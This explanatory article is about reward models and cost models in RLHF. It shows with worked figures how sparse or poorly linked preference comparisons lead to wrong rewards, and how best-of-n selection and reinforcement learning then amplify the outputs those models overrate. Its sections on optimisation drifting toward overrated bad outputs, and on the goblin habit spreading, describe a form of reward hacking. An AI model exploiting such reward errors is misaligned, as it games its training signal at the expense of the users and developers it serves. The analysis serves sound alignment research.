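# Coverage gaps inside the training distribution as a source of reward model error

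## Reward models, cost models and gaps inside their training data

A reward model is a learned function that scores an output for a given prompt or task. Developers of language models use one to train for qualities they have no formula for, such as helpfulness, clarity or tact. People or other AI systems compare pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to score the preferred outputs higher, and those scores guide the language model's training. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A cost model is a companion function that scores how harmful an output is. In much of mathematics and programming, a checker can grade the output directly, so developers don't need a learned reward, but no such checker exists for tone, safety or good advice.

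Reward models and cost models both learn from a finite set of comparisons, then score millions of outputs outside it. A coverage gap is a small part of those outputs that developers meant the models to handle but that hardly any comparisons covered. The models may score outputs in the gap wrongly because they had so few comparisons to learn from, even if they agree with human judgement on nearly all the others.

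### From comparisons to scores

For each comparison, a language model writes two outputs for the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes five- and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, though teams usually reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. The label records only which output was better, and both may be wrong. A smaller contract with a data vendor for this work costs about $500,000, with batches arriving weekly over perhaps six weeks. Many newer teams use another language model instead of human labellers.

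To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, on which the probability that a labeller prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. To fit the model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters until this loss, averaged over all comparisons, is as small as they can make it:

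loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen output two units above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen output two units below. In the second case, the next update moves the two scores towards the right order.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies. The loss has one term for each comparison in the data and no others, so the score of an unlabelled output depends entirely on what it shares with labelled ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses the simplest version for its statistical analysis, in which the reward is a weighted sum over the embedding, the vector by which the network represents a prompt and output. That vector has 4,096 entries in a model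 the size of LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B, so the comparisons have to determine thousands of weights.

### Cost models, and what developers do with the scores

Helpfulness and harmlessness can pull apart. A thorough set of instructions for a crime is more helpful than a refusal, in the narrow sense, and far more harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore had crowdworkers judge the two separately. The workers first marked each output safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model and the harmlessness rankings trained the cost model c, whose loss has extra terms:

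loss = −log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁·c(output 1)) − log σ(s₂·c(output 2))

The sign s is +1 for an output that the workers marked unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The safety terms in effect also compare each output with an imaginary output of cost zero, on the border between safe and unsafe. A cost therefore has a meaningful zero, which a reward lacks, and this shared reference point helps with connectivity, the linking of all outputs on one scale. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the ranking term still forces one of two harmless outputs to have the higher cost, and replaces the ranking with a safe-or-unsafe classifier. The safety terms weaken this objection by pushing the costs of both harmless outputs below zero, but the paper does list safe outputs that the older kind of cost model scored as unsafe.

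During training, the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Dai and colleagues add a limit on cost and a multiplier that gives cost more weight whenever training exceeds the limit. They wanted every output to meet the limit, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they constrain the average cost instead. The average can stay below the limit even if the language model produces harmful outputs every time it sees a rare kind of prompt.

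Developers also use reward models without further training, for instance in best-of-n selection, where the language model writes several outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also lists data filtering, automated evaluation and, increasingly, agent control among these uses.

### Coverage gaps and four other sources of error

The use distribution is the set of prompts and outputs for which developers intend to rely on a reward model, each weighted by how often it comes up. A coverage gap is a region with non-negligible probability under that distribution but too few comparisons to determine the reward there. Suppose a firm builds an assistant to answer medical questions in every European language, but its comparisons include none about drug doses in Welsh. People will ask such questions and the firm wants good answers to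 them, but the reward model's scores for those answers are unpredictable.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the data collection was never meant to include, such as a gene sequence pasted into the medical assistant. Collecting more data in the same way would eventually produce a Welsh dosing question, but never a gene sequence. The distinction becomes less clear once a language model trains against the reward, because its outputs change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between prediction quality on the training distribution and on the outputs of the optimised model. This measure does not separate outputs that were merely rare in the data from outputs that could not have appeared there, although the two need different fixes.

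Label noise comes from carelessness or honest mistakes, and it averages out as labels are added, so it causes the most error where there are few labels. If each labeller picks the better of two outputs 75% of the time, six labels produce a tie or a wrong majority about 17% of the time.

Labellers can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone shares the same rewards. When a reward model is fitted to pooled labels, unanimous labels push two scores apart and an even split pulls them together, so the claim in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) that the model cannot distinguish the two cases is too strong if taken literally. However, a score difference near zero may mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the population strongly favours each side, and more labels of the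 same kind will not reveal which.

Finally, the model class may be unable to express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three outputs and direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons and leaves the reward implicit. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, training can produce the opposite of the right behaviour even with perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons covering every pair, so extra labelling in the same proportions would not help.

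### What "inside the distribution" can mean

All of this assumes some way to tell whether a new point lies inside the data. Intuitively, it does if the data surround it. The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every data point, makes this idea exact. In a plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins at the data points.

Defining "inside the training data" as inside its convex hull fails in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the sample is larger than about 2^(d/2)/d, which is roughly 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions. The paper also reports a test on real images, using randomly selected dimensions from the 512 in a trained network's embedding.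 With a million ImageNet images as data, 90% of test images lay inside the hull at 10 dimensions, 26% at 20 and 1% at 30. In an embedding with thousands of dimensions, practically every new output would count as outside, including both the Welsh question and the gene sequence.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the effective number of dimensions is much smaller than it appears. Compressing a network's last layer from 128 numbers to eight, or even four, barely reduced accuracy, and in the compressed space nearly all test points lay inside the hull. At 16 dimensions about half did, which allowed a direct test of whether hull membership predicts mistakes. Hull membership was a much worse predictor than distance to the nearest training point, and a point inside the hull but far from any training data was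 likely to be misclassified. These were small classifiers of digits and photographs, so the finding may not carry over to language. Still, the two papers agree that the hull is a poor guide to accuracy.

One replacement is to use probability mass and count a region as inside if the use distribution gives it appreciable probability. This comes closest to what developers intend, but it does not determine where to draw the regions. Infinitely many different sets contain 95% of the probability, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The usual choice, keeping the points of highest density, depends on the coordinates, because stretching the space in one place lowers the density there. Changing the coordinates does not change the mass of a region that someone has already drawn.

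Distance measures can find coverage gaps without dividing the space into regions, and researchers who make maps from scattered field measurements already use them. *Predicting into unknown space* (2020) divides the distance from a new point to its nearest training point by the average distance between training points, so a value above 1 means the point is unusually far from the data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) notes that this measure treats one isolated neighbour the same as a dense cluster. The package therefore also counts the training points within a threshold distance, to account for local density. For a reward model, the results of both measures depend on the embedding. If the network places Welsh dosing questions right beside English ones, the measures will show no gap in Welsh coverage, even if the correct rewards differ.

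The third option is to name categories and count the records in each. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, call a combination of attributes uncovered when fewer records match it than some threshold, for which they cite a rule of thumb of about 30. They examined 6,889 records of criminal defendants by sex, age, race and marital status. With a threshold of 10, each attribute value was covered on its own, but 65 combinations were uncovered, not counting those that only narrowed a broader uncovered combination. For example, only two records matched "widowed and Hispanic". They then trained a classifier to predict reoffending with all Hispanic women removed from the data. Its accuracy on that group was below 50%, against 76% overall. As they put records back, accuracy on the group rose, with the gains slowing at around 40 records, while overall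 accuracy stayed at 76%. The test group had only 20 people, so the exact numbers mean little, but the problem was not visible in the overall accuracy. The drawbacks of counting are that someone must think of the categories and that the number of combinations grows quickly.

Having few comparisons in a region is not always harmful. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers that learn from sample points which parts of a picture belong to a cat. Deleting the samples around one ear made the classifiers miss 54% of the cat there, compared with less than 5% overall. Deleting a patch far from the outline lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. This is why the definition of a coverage gap refers to too few comparisons "to fix the reward there" instead of setting a number. A region's probability mass determines whether it belongs to the intended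 use. Distances and counts show how sparse the data are, but whether that matters depends on how much the true reward varies nearby.

### How chance and design leave gaps

Suppose a team draws 60,000 prompts at random from the same distribution as later use and labels one comparison for each. A kind of prompt that makes up a share p of use gets no label with probability (1 − p)^60,000, or very nearly e^(−60,000p). If the kind accounts for 1 prompt in 10,000, it gets six labels on average and almost always gets at least one. If it accounts for 1 in 100,000, the chance of no label is about 0.55. Cutting that chance to 5% would take 300,000 comparisons, and getting 30 labels on average would take three million. Even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of comparisons, according to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*.

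A kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 100,000 hardly matters if it alone is missing from the training data, but there may be very many kinds this rare. If there are 1,000, together making up 1% of use, about 549 will have no label. A service that answers a million prompts a day would receive about 5,500 prompts of these unlabeled kinds daily. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect the problem. If the reward model is right on 75% of other comparisons and 50% of these, its overall accuracy drops by 0.14 percentage points, while sampling error on a test of 5,000 comparisons is about 0.6 points.

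The sum treats each kind of prompt separately, but neural networks can generalize from one kind to another. English dosing questions may teach the reward model most of what it needs for Welsh ones. So 549 is the number of gaps in the data, and the number of wrong rewards could be much smaller. Statisticians use missing-mass estimates to gauge from data how much of real use falls into such gaps. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) distinguishes a sample that is a miniature of the population, with everything in proportion, from a Noah's Ark sample, with at least one of each kind. Random sampling produces the miniature, so it does not prevent gaps.

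Some gaps come from decisions made during data collection, which doesn't sample randomly from real use. The choice of prompts determines which topics are covered. Dai and colleagues began with open-source safety prompts, and from the second round had researchers attack the model by hand, which exposed weaknesses that the original prompts had missed. Filtering can also create gaps. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, and if the discarded items cluster in hard topics, few examples of those topics remain. The choice of models that write the outputs matters too. Lambert reports that teams favour outputs from the current family of models, which is reasonable because the reward model will soon have to score those outputs. But if the same two models write every pair, a style that neither of them uses never gets a label, however many prompts the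 team adds.

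## How missing comparisons produce wrong rewards

Missing comparisons can produce wrong rewards in three ways. When there are only a few comparisons, random variation in the labels can make the reward wrong. Two groups of outputs may each have many comparisons within them but few between them, so the data barely constrain how one group scores relative to the other. Where there are no comparisons, the reward depends on what the network learned from other outputs and in pretraining. These errors can occur even if the Bradley–Terry model describes labellers perfectly. If it does not, or if the network cannot represent the true reward, uneven sampling causes further errors that more labels do not remove.

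### Too few labels

Suppose labellers compare two outputs six times, and each output has its own fitted reward. The difference between the rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first output wins. If the first output wins four comparisons, the difference is 0.69, and if it wins five, the difference is 1.61. Changing that one label raises the predicted preference for the first output from 67% to 83%.

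Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison provides information p(1 − p) about the difference between two outputs' rewards, where p is the probability that the first output wins. This is 1/4 near even odds and drops to 0.10 when the rewards differ by 2, because a predictable label provides little information about the exact size of the gap. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is one divided by the square root of the total information. Near even odds, this is 2/√n for n comparisons, or 0.82 for six and 0.2 for 100.

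If all six labels agree, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens. The size of the gap then depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large weights. If labellers each pick the better output 75% of the time, all six labels will agree in about 18% of cases.

A reward network can greatly reduce this sampling error by pooling labels on similar outputs, if it treats the right outputs as similar.

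### Two groups with a weak link

Suppose one prompt has six answers, three short ones from one language model and three long ones from another. Labellers compare every pair within each group 100 times. They compare only one short answer with one long answer, four times, which brings the total to 604 comparisons.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, use an analogy with electrical circuits that makes the standard errors easy to work out. Each pair that labellers compared is a wire, and its conductance is the number of comparisons times the information in each. The variance of a fitted reward difference, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately the resistance between the two outputs. Near even odds, the steps are:

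- Within a group, each wire has a conductance of 100 × 1/4 = 25 and so a resistance of 0.04. Current between two answers can flow directly, or through the third answer with a resistance of 0.08. The two paths together have a resistance of 0.027, so the standard error is 0.16.
- The link between the groups has a conductance of 4 × 1/4 = 1 and so a resistance of 1.
- Between a short and a long answer that are both off the linking pair, current has to cross one group, the link and the other group. The resistance is 0.027 + 1 + 0.027 = 1.053, so the standard error is 1.03.

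If the true difference between two answers is 0.5, the fit puts them in the wrong order about 0.1% of the time within a group and about 31% of the time across groups. These figures assume normally distributed errors, which is a rough approximation when four labels link the groups. If each label is equally likely to go either way, all four agree one time in eight, and then no finite fit exists. Ford proved in 1957 that a finite fit requires a chain of wins from every output to every other.

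The errors are also nearly identical for all nine cross-group pairs, because they all come from the same link. If the four labels happen to favour the long answer, the rewards for all three long answers rise together.

Testing on held-out comparisons from the same source would barely reveal the problem, since only 4 in 604 (0.7%) pair answers from different groups. If agreement with labellers on those cross-group comparisons fell from 75% to 25%, overall accuracy would drop by a third of a percentage point. But if all six answers are equally likely in use, nine of the 15 possible pairs are cross-group.

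The same circuit calculation shows which extra labels would help:

| Comparisons collected | Total | Standard error within a group | Standard error across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per pair within groups, 4 on the link | 604 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 per pair within groups, 4 on the link | 6,004 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 100 per pair within groups, 100 on the link | 700 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| About 40 on each of the 15 pairs | 604 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

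Collecting ten times as many labels within the groups barely improves the comparison between them, while adding 96 labels that compare items across the groups reduces its error by 70%. Spreading the original 604 comparisons evenly would have reduced accuracy within the groups only slightly.

In simulations with up to 16,384 objects, Han and colleagues found that errors rose with the square root of the resistance, as the theory predicts. They also took 20 of 8,192 objects and raised the chance of comparing each with any given opponent from under 1% to 80%. The average error among the 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference well under 95% of the time. Errors in the estimates for the rarely compared opponents leave a bias that adding more opponents does not average out. A standard error can therefore be too small for a well-labelled region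 whose only links run through sparsely labelled ones.

If no comparisons link two groups of outputs, each group's scores have their own arbitrary zero. The same is true of each prompt's scores if labellers never compare outputs across prompts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. This does no harm in best-of-n selection, which only ranks answers to one prompt, but it can affect a data filter that keeps every output above a fixed score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing outputs across prompts, on the grounds that such pairs differ more in quality on average and are therefore labelled more reliably. Those comparisons would also supply the missing links between prompts.

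### A general measure of connectivity

The circuit calculation needs a separate reward for each output. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define connectivity for any class of reward models, including neural networks:

λ = the smallest value, over all f and g, of E_compared[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_use(f − g)

Here f and g are two reward functions that the network could represent, and Δf is the difference in reward that f gives to two outputs for the same prompt. The numerator measures how much f and g disagree about the pairs that labellers compared. The denominator measures how much they disagree over the outputs in use, ignoring any constant added to all the rewards for one prompt. Connectivity is low if two reward functions nearly match on every compared pair but differ widely in use, since the comparisons give little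 reason to choose one over the other. In the example, two such functions could agree within each group but disagree about how far the long answers are above the short ones.

If each of m outputs has its own reward and all are equally likely in use, λ is m times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the share of comparisons that each pair receives. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, but the second-smallest is zero only if the graph is disconnected. For the six answers, λ is 0.026. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all 15 pairs would raise it to 2.4, about 92 times as much.

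If the reward is a weighted sum over the embedding, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix:

Σ_use^(−1/2) Σ_compared Σ_use^(−1/2)

Σ_compared measures how much the embeddings of the two outputs in a compared pair differ in each direction, and Σ_use measures how much the embeddings of outputs for the same prompt vary in use. The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which compared outputs differ least relative to the variation in use. Σ_compared is closely related to the information matrix, which is the basis of optimal design.

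Pukdee and colleagues then derive a bound on the error. If the network can express the true reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ over a random draw of n comparisons:

average squared error in use ≤ (K / λ) × (1/c) × (R + M√(log(2/δ) / n))

The error on the left is the error in reward differences, and K is a fixed constant. R measures how well the network could fit random labels, and so how easily it overfits. The bound assumes that all rewards lie between −B and B. Given that range, c is the least information that a comparison can carry, and M grows with B. The proof first bounds the error on the kinds of pairs that labellers compare, then divides by the connectivity λ to bound the error when the reward model is used. Halving λ therefore doubles the bound.

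The bound is too loose to predict errors. c is 0.10 for B = 1 but only 0.000045 for B = 5, which makes the guarantee about 2,300 times weaker. The last term also shrinks only as 1/√n, whereas the variance in the six-answer example shrinks as 1/n.

A large error matters only if it changes a ranking or a decision. The fitted reward model ranks two outputs correctly whenever its error is smaller than the true difference between them, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. Their bound on accuracy takes the share of pairs whose margin is at least k and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/(k²λ), so wide margins can make up for weak connectivity (a small λ).

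One experiment tested these ideas on artificial data with 16 items, which served as both prompts and responses. A small neural network defined the true rewards, and a second network of the same design learned from simulated comparisons. The experiment varied connectivity by changing how often low-scoring and high-scoring responses appeared as the rejected output. Connectivity peaked at about 4.0 when the sampling was tilted slightly towards low-scoring rejected responses. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all rejected responses were low-scoring, and to 0.006 when nearly all were high-scoring.

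Low connectivity consistently came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to λ describing the worst case, since the true reward may not be among the functions that are hard to learn, but that would explain the opposite pattern, good accuracy despite low connectivity. Small margins are a more likely reason, and other experiments in the paper support this. When the researchers spaced the true rewards evenly without changing their order, the network needed fewer comparisons to rank them well. When they instead chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity, accuracy improved only if the margins were already large. The estimate of λ could also be too high, because it comes from a search for the two functions that are hardest to distinguish, and the search may miss them.

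These experiments used only 16 items and relied on the true reward to design the sampling, which nobody can do in practice. Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on four real preference datasets, but they consider how to improve it in practice an open question.

### Where there are no labels

Connectivity is zero if outputs in use vary in some direction in which no compared pair varies. If the reward is a weighted sum over a fixed embedding, each training step changes the weights only along the embedding differences of compared pairs. A direction at right angles to all of those differences keeps its initial weight, however long training lasts, unless a penalty shrinks it towards zero. If one such direction separates correct from incorrect drug doses in Welsh, the comparisons have no effect on that part of the reward. Developers who train the whole network also change the embedding,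 which may bring the Welsh doses closer to the English ones that labellers compared, but they have no labels with which to check this.

Networks tend to give an unlabelled output roughly the same reward as labelled outputs with similar embeddings. This produces wrong rewards when a small difference in the text matters a lot, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose. Kriging also assumes that nearby points have similar values, and gives a formula for how uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

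Pretraining affects both a reward model's starting point and which answers it treats as similar. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. Each reward model then scored every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based one did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The two language models' word probabilities already differed in this way before reward training.

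With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but persisted from about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, the two models became close only with roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000.

The question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so these differences are not errors in themselves. Christian and colleagues also did not count how many of the comparisons were relevant to such questions. Their experiments do show that two reward models trained on identical labels can still disagree systematically, and that more data reduces the disagreement slowly.

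### Uneven sampling when the model class is wrong

If some reward function in the class matches every preference probability, uneven sampling only affects how quickly the fit approaches it. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the expected loss is the average mismatch between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compare it. A function that matches every probability makes every mismatch zero, so the weights do not matter. If no function can do this, the fit must have errors somewhere, and minimizing the loss allows larger ones on pairs that rarely appear.

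The three-output example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* is simple enough to work by hand. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second output is best. The language model has a single adjustable parameter, and the rewards implicit in it always have the form a, −a and 0, up to a constant. Each pair calls for a different value of a:

- The first output is better than the third by 1, which requires a = 1.
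- The second is better than the first by 1, which requires a = −0.5.
- The second is better than the third by 2, which requires a = −2.

If labellers mostly compare the first output with the third, a ends up near 1. The best output then gets the lowest reward, so the language model produces it less often after training. If they mostly compare the first with the second, a ends up near −0.5 and the best output gets the highest reward, but the other two are in the wrong order. With unlimited labels, minimizing the loss gives the second output a lower reward than the first once labellers compare the first and third more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, which is a modest imbalance for preference data. But a model with one parameter is an extreme case, and a large network can usually come much closer to the true rewards.

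A larger network does not help if no set of scores could reproduce people's preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three people who each rank three outputs consistently, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The paper also proves that the best Bradley–Terry fit matches each output's average win rate against the outputs in the sample, so the fitted rewards must depend on the sample whenever the model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly.

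If the sample contains equal numbers of A, B and C, all three get the same reward. If nearly all the sampled outputs are C, B's reward is 0.69 above C's and A's is 0.69 below C's. The reward model then predicts that people will choose B over A 80% of the time, but they actually choose A two times out of three. The reward model ranks A first if nearly all the outputs are B, and C first if nearly all are A.

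When preferences do not fit a Bradley–Terry model, more data does not correct the resulting error. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on artificial preferences of this kind. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for preferences that the model could match. Low connectivity also magnifies the error from this mismatch in a version of their error bound that allows for a wrong model class.

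Near-duplicates can unintentionally make a sample uneven. In the example with A, B and C, one extra copy of C breaks the tie and puts B first. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, under the standard fitting method, adding near-copies of one output can substantially change the rewards of others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that language models often produce several versions of the same answer. One remedy is to weight outputs in the loss according to how similar they are to the rest of the sample. This provably works if preferences change smoothly between similar outputs, but the result depends on how developers measure similarity.

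Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both outputs and directly predicts which one people will choose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it would learn the right probability for every pair that appears in the data, however rarely. They acknowledge that with finite data, its accuracy would still depend on how many comparisons each region contains.

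## How optimisation finds errors in rare regions

Errors in rare regions barely affect test accuracy. They can still determine what the trained system does, because optimisation favours the outputs that score highest, including those that the reward model overrates.

### Picking the best of n outputs

Suppose 0.1% of a language model's outputs fall in a region of bad outputs that the reward model rates above everything else. Best-of-n selection returns an output from the region whenever at least one of the n outputs lands there. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 1.6% at n = 16, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. If the reward model underrated the region instead, selection would rarely return an output from it. So even if a reward model's errors cancel out on average, the selected outputs come disproportionately from the regions it overrates.

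This assumes that every prompt has the same 0.1% chance of producing a bad output. If the region instead contains every answer to 0.1% of prompts, such as dosing questions in Welsh, selection returns an output from it for 0.1% of prompts, whatever the value of n. Selection magnifies errors on outputs that are rare among the answers to one prompt, but it doesn't make rare prompts more common.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how much reward best-of-n loses compared with an ideal model. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is:

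loss ≤ C / n + √(n × ε²)

C measures how rarely the starting model writes what the ideal model would write. If the ideal model writes only the best 1% of the starting model's outputs, in the same proportions, C is 100. ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the starting model's outputs. The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output, and the second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow in the way the second term describes. A related bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) grows with the reward model's largest error on any output, however rare that output is.

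### Do more samples cause more mistakes?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, using two small language models and two reward models on competition mathematics problems. As n grew, the selected answer switched from right to wrong more often, and did so more with reward models than with majority voting. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 samples, although the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples kept rising. Since accuracy stayed flat, switches from wrong to right must have roughly balanced the new mistakes.

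Li and colleagues suspect that larger samples contain more rare responses, which the reward model never learned to score. In support, they found that the highest-scoring wrong answer to a problem had usually appeared fewer than five times among the samples. But an answer can be rare among one model's samples and still resemble many outputs in the reward model's training data. Wrong answers also tend to be scattered, so a randomly chosen wrong response might usually have a rare answer too. Testing the explanation would require comparing the top-scoring wrong answers with wrong answers in general.

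Random errors in the scores could produce the same pattern without any coverage gap. Suppose 60% of answers are right and the reward model always ranks right above wrong, except that one answer in 100, chosen at random, gets an extremely high score. Best-of-n then picks a right answer 96% of the time at n = 10, 71% at n = 128 and 60% at n = 512, because the winner in a large sample is almost always one of these randomly inflated answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this as a winner's curse, in which the highest-scoring option is likely to have a score that is too high. But accuracy keeps rising with n if the noise follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every answer and right answers score higher on average. Li and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the reward models made occasional large errors, but not that coverage gaps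 caused them.

### Reinforcement learning shifts probability the same way

In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. If training reaches the optimum, each output's new probability is proportional to:

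starting probability × e^(β × reward)

β is the optimisation pressure, and it is higher when the penalty is weaker. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use this formula to study a language model that rarely writes bad outputs and a reward model that overrates them. Suppose the bad outputs start at 0.1% and the reward model scores them 1 above all others, when they should be 1 below:

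| Optimisation pressure β | Share of bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

The reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is only 0.004. Labelling more of those outputs at random barely helps if each label corrects only its own output. If there are 1,000 bad outputs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn per label, 37% of them remain uncorrected after a million labels. The optimisation pressure at which bad outputs make up half the total rises only from 6.9 to 7.9. A real reward model would need far fewer labels because it generalises from one output to similar ones.

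### Which reward errors harm training

The formula describes where training ends up if it runs to the optimum, but real training stops earlier. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied what happens along the way. In the simplest version of their setting, where outputs share no features, the push on each output equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. An output with a probability of 0.1% therefore starts with a hundredth of the push on an output with a probability of 10% and the same advantage. From this they work out the effects of different errors:

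| Reward error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Training can settle on the bad output |
| A bad output scores in the middle, and the model writes it more often than the best one | Training can stall there |
| An output has a wrong score that is still below the model's average | Usually none, unless the output is actually the best |
| The model hardly ever writes the wrongly scored output | Very little over a limited training time |
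| A mediocre output scores too low, and the model writes it more often than the best one | Training can reach the best output sooner |

In one simulation, the true rewards were 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Training with these rewards first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled. Surprisingly, when the researchers lowered the mediocre output's score to an inaccurate −1, training went straight to the best output.

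The guarantee behind the fourth row covers only very rare regions, so it conflicts less with the argument about rare regions than it seems to. The maximum starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. With features of length 1, a reward error of 1 and one unit of training time, it keeps the effect on output probabilities below one percentage point only if the region's starting probability is under one in a million. A region that starts at 0.1% is far outside the guarantee, although the bound may be much stricter than necessary.

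Shang and colleagues also trained four language models against 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. When they ignored wrong rankings that are harmless under their theory, reward model accuracy usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to outputs that the language model was unlikely to write did not consistently help, so the experiment provides little support for disregarding errors on rare outputs.

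### Rare outputs and new outputs

Best-of-n can return only outputs that the language model wrote, and the formula for reinforcement learning multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. In theory, then, both methods make some existing outputs more frequent but never create new ones. This matters because labelling more of the starting model's outputs would eventually cover the rare ones, but not outputs that the model could never produce.

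In practice, it is hard to know which of the two has happened. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, however small, so an output described as "never produced" is usually one that nobody saw in a sample. Suppose a kind of output has a probability of one in 10 million before training. A team that reads 100,000 outputs at that point has a 1% chance of seeing it. If training then makes it 22,000 times likelier, it turns up in 0.2% of outputs and looks new. The team can compute the starting model's probability for one particular text, but not for a whole kind of output, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of more texts than anyone can list.

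Training can also spread a habit to places where the reward never applied, because outputs share features in a neural network. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began using goblins and other creatures in its metaphors. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then found many such outputs in the data for a later model, which would have reinforced the habit. Training made an existing quirk more common because the reward was wrong about creature words, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that a lack of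 comparisons caused that error.

### Poor options that look good, and good options that look poor

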